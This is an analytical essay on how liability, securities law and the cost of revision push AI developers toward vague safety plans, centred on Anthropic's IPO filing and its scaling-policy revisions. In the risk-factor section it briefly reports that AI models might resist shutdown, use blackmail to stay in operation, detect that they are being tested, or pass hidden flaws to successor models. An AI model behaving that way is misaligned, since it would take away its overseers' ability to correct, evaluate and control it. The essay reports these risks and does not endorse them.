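New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The false-statement rule and its exception are the same as California's. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), differs from California's by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. It also lets a new state office write rules to implement the act,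 so the office might eventually decide how much detail is enough.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is one voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed those duties would apply to only about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

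A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agrees to carry out the measures in its framework. At least once a year, it must also check whether it has done so and record any failures and the reasons for them. The missed 24-hour deadline would go into that record. Unlike the American laws, the Code also sets substantive safety requirements. The framework has to be state of the art, and the company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company still writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but it has to justify them.

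The fines can also be much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The fines are for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, so missing a deadline in a framework would matter mainly as evidence that the company wasn't managing its risks as the Act requires.

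| Law | Duty | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework that covers the same topics "in detail" and comply with it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU), with the Code as an optional way to comply | Assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories also carry out their frameworks and proceed only if risks are acceptable | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

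The Code also requires details that official plans usually lack. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Their reports on individual models must outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards they plan for later versions. These details are easier to write because the Code provides that the AI Office, the EU body that receives these documents, will treat information about future developments as "subject to change" and handle it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. If fear of liability keeps dates and probabilities out of public plans, these filings should contain more of them, though outsiders mostly can't check whether they do.

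### Text that is easy to follow

A company that must comply with its own framework has a reason to write one that it can't easily break. Instead of the 24-hour commitment, it might publish this: "If a model fails test X, senior leadership will review the result and take appropriate measures, which may include pausing training." The company could then keep training past 24 hours and still comply, as long as senior leadership reviewed the result and made a defensible decision. This wording would remove nearly all of the company's legal risk under SB 53 because it commits the company to little more than a review.

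Anthropic may have done something similar. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher reports that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. She concludes that Anthropic tried to promise as little as the law allowed.

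A company might have a more innocent reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting a stable text for regulators while it often revises its main policy. Either way, it can now depart from its detailed policy without breaking the duty to comply with its framework. But SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements still applies to whatever a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in either document.

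Other cases that Gallagher describes show how much the wording matters once someone accuses a company of breaking its rules. xAI's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but under that law a prosecutor would have an unusually simple case.

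OpenAI had more room to argue in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher says the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear. Google had a similar dispute over its promise to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". An update to its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google still said the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

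A precise sentence also gives the company a reason to interpret test results favorably. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, says Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. In the example, the company could avoid stopping by deciding that the model had narrowly passed test X.

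These laws explain only part of the vagueness in official plans. Companies were publishing vague plans in 2023, well before any of the laws applied. The American penalties are also tiny for these companies. Gallagher notes that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion when California's maximum penalty for a violation was $1 million. A company's lawyers might worry more about a lawsuit by the attorney general than about the penalty, because the lawsuit could attract publicity and expose internal documents.

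### The same sentence in a blog post

Suppose the company never published the sentence, but one of its safety researchers did, in a personal blog post with a note that the post doesn't speak for the company. The company again trains until Thursday.

An employee can commit a company to something only if they have authority. They have actual authority if the company has given them the power to make that kind of promise, and apparent authority if the company's own behaviour reasonably leads outsiders to think it has. Merely claiming to speak for the company isn't enough. A researcher would rarely have actual authority to promise when a training run will stop, and the disclaimer makes it hard for a reader to claim they believed the researcher had it.

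The disclaimer removes most of the liability for breaking a promise. SB 53 doesn't require the company to follow the post, because the post isn't the company's framework. The post also probably doesn't count as the company's statement under SB 53's false-statement rule or section 5 of the FTC Act. The disclaimer would be weaker if the company's behaviour contradicted it, for example if salespeople sent the post to customers or the company published it on its own site. It would also be less convincing from a chief executive, who can stop a training run and usually speaks for the company in public.

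A disclaimer does much less to keep the post out of a trial. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D) lets a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed". This applies even if the employer did not authorise the employee to speak.

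If a researcher who runs test X writes that the company's last two models nearly failed it, the hospital could probably use the post in federal court as evidence that they did. It probably couldn't use the same remark from someone in marketing, whose job has nothing to do with the test. The rule also doesn't cover posts the researcher writes after leaving, so in this respect former employees can write at less risk to the company than current ones. California's state courts have a narrower rule, which generally requires the speaker to have authority to speak for the company on the subject, so a disclaimer would help more there.

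Coming from a researcher, the 24-hour sentence is a recommendation and asserts no fact about the company's models. But the hospital could use it to show that the company knew about the danger. That use isn't hearsay, because the hospital doesn't need to prove that the researcher was right. Courts generally treat what employees know about matters within their job as known to the company. If the post explained why failing test X was dangerous and how little it would cost the company to stop training, it might be as useful to the hospital as the low price of a radio receiver was in the tugboat case. A vague post about the need for caution would be of little use as evidence.

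When a researcher rather than the company publishes a specific plan, the company therefore avoids most of the risk of being sued over a broken promise, but the plan may help someone prove that the company was careless. The post may not add much evidence, because the researcher has probably made the same point in internal messages, which the hospital's lawyers could demand before trial. Even if the company forbade the post, the recommendation might still come out in court.

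### Whether documentation lowers liability

Kierans and colleagues would dispute much of the case for vagueness, because they argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They cite aviation software standards, which require developers to document their work throughout a product's life so that regulators can audit it. They also cite a nuclear industry study by Decker and Rauhut, which included judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its exposure and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to record every capability they discover and every safety measure they take, and to write a safety case for each major model.

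The argument is mostly right for past conduct. Suppose the company's records show that engineers repeated test X three times on Monday, found a fault, asked an outside expert to check their work and only then decided to go on. These records would be a strong defence against the hospital. Without them, the jury would see that the company had ignored a clear rule. Records can also hurt the company, for instance by showing that a manager overruled the engineers to meet a launch date. But witnesses and messages might reveal that anyway, and a company that usually behaves well should gain more from good records than it loses.

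The examples from aviation and nuclear power mainly concern how companies build, test and manage systems they already have, so they don't show that a company lowers its liability by announcing what it will do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Kierans and colleagues also cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but there the protection comes from the limit itself. They propose a similar limit for AI developers that earn a safety certificate. That might make developers less afraid of making specific promises, but no such law protects them now.

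A specific promise helps a company that keeps it. If training had stopped on Tuesday, the company could have shown the jury the rule and its records of following it. The promise's legal value depends on how likely the company is to keep it. A company can be fairly sure about a monitoring system it already runs, but much less sure about what it will do with a model that automates most of its research. That fits how official documents are written, since they tend to be most exact about safeguards already in use.

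A company could keep a detailed plan private. The plan would still help it prepare, and customers could hardly claim that they were misled by a document they had never seen. But a customer that sued the company could demand the plan and use it much as it would use a public one. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise staff to discuss the most sensitive contingencies without writing them down. A search of the company's files could then miss a plan that its leaders had already agreed on.

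## How securities law shapes what a company says

Suppose the company that trained until Thursday has shareholders. A newspaper reports the failed test on Friday, the share price drops a tenth, and some shareholders sue. Unlike the hospital, they don't need to show that the model hurt anyone. They claim that the company told investors training would stop within 24 hours, and that they overpaid for their shares because they believed it.

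Anthropic became much more exposed to lawsuits like this on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It closed that day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A one per cent fall from that value would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, far more than the penalties under SB 53.

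### False statements and half-truths

The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security, as well as half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect, so even an unlikely AI catastrophe could be material.

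Shareholders also have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused their loss. If the company planned to stop within 24 hours when it published the sentence, breaking the promise later isn't fraud. So the shareholders would search the company's files for signs that its leaders never meant to keep the promise or knew that the engineers couldn't. The spokesperson's false assurance on Wednesday would give them a better case.

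A company that says nothing is much safer. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b) and must identify a statement that the silence made misleading. A company that has never discussed halting training therefore usually isn't liable under Rule 10b-5 for having no plan to do so, though the lack of a plan might count against it in a negligence case.

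### The stricter rule for a prospectus

A company planning an initial public offering (IPO) files a registration statement called an S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, the document that investors are supposed to read before they buy shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in the statement, even if it made them innocently. Buyers generally don't have to prove that they relied on the false passage. Directors, underwriters and the executives who sign the statement are liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

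Damages for a false statement in a prospectus can be very large. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide on a comparison site that earns referral fees, reports from the final prospectus that Anthropic and its founders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.34 billion in total. If a false sentence in the prospectus alone caused the price to fall to $73, and every share offered were still held by a buyer who could claim, the damages would be $9.8 billion. They would probably be lower in practice, because buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement. Staff could sell up to 315 million other shares from the first day of trading, which makes tracing hard for anyone who bought on the open market.

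Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. A plan the company sincerely held on that day doesn't become false because the company changes its mind in March. But the company would have to defend its sincerity in court, with billions of dollars at stake, and it could have avoided the dispute by leaving the plan out.

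Securities law also limits what a company can say while it prepares to list, because publicity can count as an illegal early offer of shares. When Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, it used an SEC rule that permits only a bare notice. An exemption lets a private company keep giving its customers factual information during this period, but it doesn't cover forward-looking information, such as management's plans. The exemption for companies that are already listed covers both.

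Executives can still speak publicly, at some risk. Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google ended up reprinting it in the prospectus, making it subject to liability under section 11. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, Hindustan Times reported speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its draft S-1.

### Safety assurances in court

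Courts distinguish between claims that an investor could check and general optimism, which lawyers call puffery. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules. In 2016, the US government barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious violations, and its share price fell. Shareholders sued, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). The court called such statements "banal and vague" and held that no reasonable investor would rely on them. It also noted that Cigna had surrounded the statements with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

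Shareholders sued BP over some of its safety assurances. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company promised to improve process safety, which means preventing fires, leaks and explosions in industrial equipment. It told investors about a new safety management system for its operations. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and shareholders learned that the system did not cover rigs BP hired from contractors, including Deepwater Horizon. In 2012 a federal judge in Texas, Keith Ellison, dismissed claims over some of BP's statements but let others proceed, including claims about where the system applied.

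That ruling only allowed the shareholders' case to proceed. They later failed to win permission to sue as a class over the statements BP made before the spill. The statement to investors that cost BP the most was its public claim that 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, when internal estimates ran as high as 146,000. BP paid the SEC $525 million to settle the resulting charges.

An AI company's lawyer could conclude from the Cigna and BP cases that specific safety claims are legally riskier than general ones. "We have policies for evaluating dangerous capabilities" resembles Cigna's language and is fairly safe. "We monitor every internal use of our coding agents" is more like BP's description of its system, since a single unmonitored team would make it false. OpenAI nevertheless published a monitoring claim about as specific as that, but limited it to standard internal coding deployments.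 BP's legal trouble came from a claim that was broader than the facts, and a company can avoid that by writing the exceptions into the claim. This is much harder for a plan about systems that don't exist yet, because nobody knows what the exceptions will be.

### Opinions and forecasts

Much of a safety plan is opinion, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). A supplier of drugs to nursing homes had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. If a company says "we believe our conduct is lawful", for instance, investors may assume it has asked a lawyer.

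Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, considered a company whose junior lawyer had doubts while six senior colleagues approved, and said the company needn't disclose the junior lawyer's doubts. An AI company could therefore write "we believe our safeguards would contain a model that automates research" even if a few of its researchers disagreed. It would risk liability if most of the people who had tested the safeguards thought they would fail.

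Kagan also explained that a company can avoid the problem by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Bowman hedged *The Checklist* in much this way. Omnicare allows an official plan with similar hedges, so the case doesn't explain why companies rarely publish one.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans and objectives for future operations. In a private lawsuit, it protects a listed company that labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make events turn out differently. Even without the warnings, the company is protected unless the plaintiff proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an IPO, or statements by companies that have not yet begun filing public reports.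 Before its listing, Anthropic could rely only on an older and less certain doctrine, under which courts read a forecast together with the warnings around it.

The table applies these rules to several sentences about stopping a training run.

| Sentence | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "We are deeply committed to safety." | Too vague for an investor to rely on |
| "We believe we could stop a dangerous training run quickly." | An opinion. It misleads if the company doesn't hold it, or hides facts that undermine its apparent basis |
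| "If a model fails test X, we will stop training within 24 hours." | A plan. The safe harbour can protect it in a listed company's reports, but not in an IPO prospectus |
| "We have always stopped training within 24 hours of a failed test." | A statement about the past, with no special protection |
| "We may be unable to stop a dangerous training run in time." | A risk factor. It helps the company, unless this has already happened |

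If fear of lawsuits keeps companies from making forecasts, a safe harbour should lead them to make more. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson tested this in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). They compared the earnings and sales forecasts that 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies issued before and after the 1995 law. In the first year under the law, more of the companies issued forecasts, and the average number per company rose. Both increases were statistically significant.

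This is decent evidence that liability suppresses some forecasts. It would be stronger if the law had covered only some of the companies, because the rest would provide a comparison. The late 1990s were good years for technology firms, so they might have published more forecasts anyway. Analysts also constantly ask for earnings forecasts and punish companies that don't provide them. Hardly any shareholders ask when a developer would stop a training run, so the same legal protection might produce far fewer safety plans than earnings forecasts.

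Some companies have gone public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. These companies often published revenue projections for years ahead, while companies in ordinary IPOs rarely did. Many lawyers thought the safe harbour covered SPAC mergers until the SEC ruled it out in 2024. The difference in projections fits the idea that liability affects what companies publish, but many of the SPAC companies also had little revenue yet and needed projections to attract investors.

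### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. That is about 28 per cent against roughly 15. Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

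The SEC's Item 105, quoted in *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* (Broughel, Lohnes and Stickel, 2026), requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky". Once the company is listed, it has a second legal reason to give these warnings, because they can help it qualify for the safe harbour for forward-looking statements.

Several of Anthropic's warnings are unusually frank. It told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to CBS News, it also warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. It said a model that helps build its successor might pass on flaws that people would struggle to detect, and it doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. In an earlier draft that Wang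 and Soni reviewed for Reuters, Anthropic warned that models may realise when someone is testing them, which significantly limits the company's ability to judge their safety.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has let shareholders sue companies that described a danger as merely possible after it had already occurred. Anthropic seems to have been careful to avoid this in its IPO filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code in 2025 to attack about 30 targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing also cites this year's cybersecurity incidents as examples of AI autonomy leading to unintended results.

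The duty to disclose still has limits. In *Sodha v. Golubowski*, which concerned the IPO of the trading app Robinhood, the same court held that Item 105 itself requires a company to disclose only future risks, not past events. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Vacates In Part Dismissal Of Proposed Securities Class Action* (2025) describes the decision, which revived other parts of the lawsuit.

BioAge, a drug company, benefited in court from saying less about a specific danger. It had warned IPO investors about "unexpected" or "atypical" side effects from a weight-loss drug, then abandoned the drug about nine weeks later because some patients had raised liver enzymes. According to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants Motion To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2025), the investors who sued lost partly because BioAge had never mentioned liver enzymes, so it had made no statement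 about them that an omission could make misleading. The investors also failed to show that the side effect had been inevitable. A company is therefore legally safer if it covers every important kind of danger, but giving details of each one doesn't always make it safer.

Anthropic has much less reason to describe what it would do about the dangers. Item 105 doesn't require a response plan, and SEC staff often tell companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors because that language can make a danger look smaller than it is. Anthropic reports that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Investors learn that a release decision may be wrong, but not which test result would lead Anthropic to hold a model back.

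The SEC could require more disclosure. Since 2023 it has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they assess and manage cybersecurity risks, but it has no similar rule for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

A plan that would cost shareholders money is partly an exception. If Anthropic had firmly decided to stop training for a year at some point, investors would want to know, and describing its growth prospects without mentioning the decision could be misleading. But it could deal with this by warning that it "may delay or pause development, which could reduce revenue", without having to publish a trigger, a date or a condition for resuming.

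### The filing and a researcher's estimate

In its most quoted sentence, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without enough safeguards and oversight. It adds that the risk is greatest if people misuse such systems or give them a high degree of autonomy. The sentence contains no probability or date, and the danger depends on conditions Anthropic is trying to prevent.

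About a month before the public filing, Wang and Soni reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His estimate is specific about probability and timing, and it isn't limited to careless developers. Reuters' paraphrase leaves it unclear whether he meant everyone or a large number of people. The estimate also isn't a safety plan, because it doesn't specify what anyone should do.

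An official figure would create legal work for little legal benefit. If Anthropic wrote "we estimate the risk at 10 per cent", investors could ask what the estimate was based on, how many senior researchers had put it higher, and when the company had last updated it. Under *Omnicare*, the company could answer by calling the figure tentative and publishing the range of staff estimates. It could also give no figure, which is easier and almost certainly legal. Hubinger's estimate may help Anthropic a little in court, since investors will struggle to claim that the company hid a worry its own researcher had made public.

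Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk in its S-1 only briefly and "in the passive voice". He thinks the company treats alignment there as an ordinary engineering problem, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a report on the Greek news site Newsbeast, partly supports his point about tone. According to the report, the filing attributes the warning about humanity's survival to researchers and policymakers, and also lists political retaliation among the company's risks.

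Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than most investors are, and some of what bothers him comes from the format, since Item 105 covers risks to an investment. According to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*, the columnist counted 69,800 words of risk factors in a 240,000-word document and objected that Anthropic mostly presents the dangers as costs to itself and its shareholders. That is roughly what the rule requires. Securities law also has a gap, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no shareholders to sue. The law deals with existential risk mainly through smaller events, such as an accident or a new regulation, that would lower the share price first.

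His complaint about plans is harder to attribute to the format. He thinks the S-1 shows that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of Amodei's proposals to apply across the industry. In the earlier draft, Anthropic said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases.

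On the first day of trading, however, Amodei said "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This sounds firmer than the position Mowshowitz describes, but it has no trigger or date and depends on the company's own confidence. A court would find it hard to call the statement false unless Anthropic deployed a model that its leaders privately thought unsafe. Still, Anthropic couldn't count on the safe harbour, because the offering had not yet closed and a judge might well decide that a speech at the opening bell was connected with the IPO.

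The State of AI, a little-known site that covers the industry, argues that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk with few consequences, but that a prospectus makes such talk a legal representation. The change is real but small in this case. A false claim about safeguards in the S-1 could cost billions, but saying "AI could pose existential risks" carries very little legal risk because no plausible event would prove it wrong.

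John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, discussed these warnings in September, before the S-1 was public. According to a piece in Hindustan Times, he said that Anthropic may already have disclosed its risks sufficiently, and that once the SEC has signed off on the disclosures, they limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. He added that product liability is a different matter. His main point is sound, though the SEC's clearance doesn't certify that a prospectus is true. The warnings themselves protect the company, because investors who bought shares after reading that a model might escape control can't easily claim they weren't warned. The hospital from the earlier example bought no shares, so a warning to investors wouldn't weaken its claim.

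### Who has to be careful

Several AI developers besides Anthropic have public shareholders. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, both of which are listed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba are listed too. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, where US rules mostly don't apply. OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are private. OpenAI has filed for an IPO, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it no longer planned to list this year.

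A stock market listing doesn't seem to be the main cause of vague safety plans. Google DeepMind made its firmest promise to put models on hold about two decades after its parent went public. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, months before it filed its draft S-1. It may already have been thinking about investors, and Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies' shares too. But private companies have few investors, who can question management directly, so these companies have less reason to fear lawsuits over a published plan.

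A researcher who publishes a plan is in a different legal position from the company. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. Someone who only drafts it for another person, as a speechwriter does, is not its maker. Anthropic is therefore the maker of its official plans, even if researchers write every word, and Hubinger is the maker of his own posts. The company could become responsible for a post by sending it to investors or customers. The researcher would be liable for fraud only if the post was knowingly or recklessly false and the rule's other conditions were met, so an honest best guess about superintelligence would not make the researcher liable.

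Chief executives have less freedom. Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, bars a listed company from giving material information to selected investors or analysts before the public gets it. The rule covers directors, executives, press and investor-relations officers, and employees who regularly talk to investors or analysts. In 2012 Reed Hastings of Netflix wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated and took no action against him, but it warned in 2013 that an executive's personal page is unlikely to count as public disclosure unless the company has told investors to look there. Amodei's essays on his own website raise the same problem if they contain news about Anthropic.

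Most safety researchers fall outside Regulation FD, but they often hold material non-public information, meaning unreleased facts that investors would care about. The law bars them from trading on it or tipping off others for personal benefit. A public blog post is rarely a tip in that sense, but it can still break the author's duty of confidentiality. A listed company also has strong reasons to check posts before they appear, because news of a delayed model or a bad test result could now move its share price within minutes.

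The timing of a post can also cause trouble. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares from the first day. A researcher who sold on Monday and published an alarming post on Tuesday would probably have to explain the sale, even if the post contained no secrets.

A researcher can still fairly easily publish a plan written in general terms, such as "A developer whose model fails test X should stop training", because it reveals nothing about any company. "Our next model failed test X in October, so we should stop" would be more useful to readers, but the researcher probably couldn't post it without permission. Hubinger can presumably keep giving his estimate after the listing, but if unpublished results led him to raise it from 10 to 20 per cent, he might have to leave out the evidence.

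## The cost of changing a published promise

Even if nobody could sue a company, it would still have a reason to avoid specific promises. Plans for advanced AI often turn out to be wrong, and changing a published plan usually hurts a company more than it hurts a researcher.

### A small model

Suppose someone is deciding whether to publish a specific statement about the future, such as the 24-hour sentence. Publishing it brings a gain, g, because readers learn something, colleagues get a target and other developers may copy the idea. There is also a chance, r, that the speaker will have to revise the statement later, and revising it costs R. The expected cost of publishing is r times R, so the speaker should publish if

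g > r × R.

The numbers below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Speaker and statement | g | r | R | r × R | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, specific | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | No |
| Researcher, specific | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Company, vague | 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Yes |

The company and the researcher have much the same evidence, so they are equally likely to be wrong. The company would gain more from publishing the specific statement, since more people would act on it, but a revision would do it 20 times as much harm. It would publish the statement if the harm from a revision (R) fell below 10 or the probability of a revision (r) fell below 0.25. The researcher's R is smaller than the gain from publishing, so publishing is worthwhile even for a researcher who is certain to revise the statement. The company does best with a vague version, which is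 less useful to readers but rarely needs changing.

R is high for a company mainly because other people rely on what it publishes. Once Anthropic announces a safeguard, its engineers and sales staff plan around it, and customers and officials may too. Changing the text is also slow. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The company must then publish what it changed. Legal penalties for departing from a framework also add to R, but not by much for companies this rich.

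A researcher who changes their mind can add a note to the top of an old post. Readers may even think better of a researcher who admits a mistake, whereas many would treat the same admission from a company as a retreat. Bowman called *The Checklist* a snapshot, so he had very little to withdraw when, a month later, Anthropic replaced the framework he had relied on. Changing a published position is probably harder for senior staff, because readers treat their posts as a guide to what the company will do.

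### The policy before version 3.0

Anthropic learned early that a precise promise can produce an embarrassing failure. The first version of its policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, and that the extra time had improved the tests. It listed three other shortfalls, judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. If the first version had required tests "regularly", Anthropic would have had no delay to report, but outsiders could not have told whether it was keeping to a schedule.

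Anthropic made a more serious revision in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led the work on version 3.0, says staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time they had.

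The higher levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined, were a bigger problem. Karnofsky says people generally understood that these levels would require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. By early 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He thought the protections could plausibly be ready by then only if Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same.

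### Two accounts of the same change

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, about a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it. He published a long post about it that day, noting that the views were his own, not Anthropic's. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company.

He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But many readers saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

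Karnofsky had thought of the first policy as a draft that Anthropic would keep improving, and it frustrated him that many people considered any loosening dishonourable. If he had shared that attitude in 2023, he says, he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design". This directly supports the model, since it means a higher R would have led him to promise less. But he is recalling this while defending a change he led, so his account deserves some caution.

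The old policy also caused a problem before it was revised. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. The people assessing the model knew that such a finding could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do little public good. This created the pressure he described to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He felt a similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

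Anthropic published its own announcement on the same day. It covers much of the same ground, but the two accounts differ on several points.

| Question | Anthropic's announcement | Karnofsky's post |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the policy change? | Test results were ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. | Mainly because the design had flaws. He regards the lack of political will as old news. |
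| Did the old policy distort risk assessment? | No discussion of pressure. Anthropic says it took precautions when results were unclear. | He felt strong pressure, though he thinks the company's decisions were reasonable. |
| What would the higher levels have required? | Safeguards that might be impossible without collective action. | A pause of perhaps years, or something close to it, which he thinks would have been a mistake. |
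| Will a frontier company pause alone? | No forecast. | He expects none to pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. |

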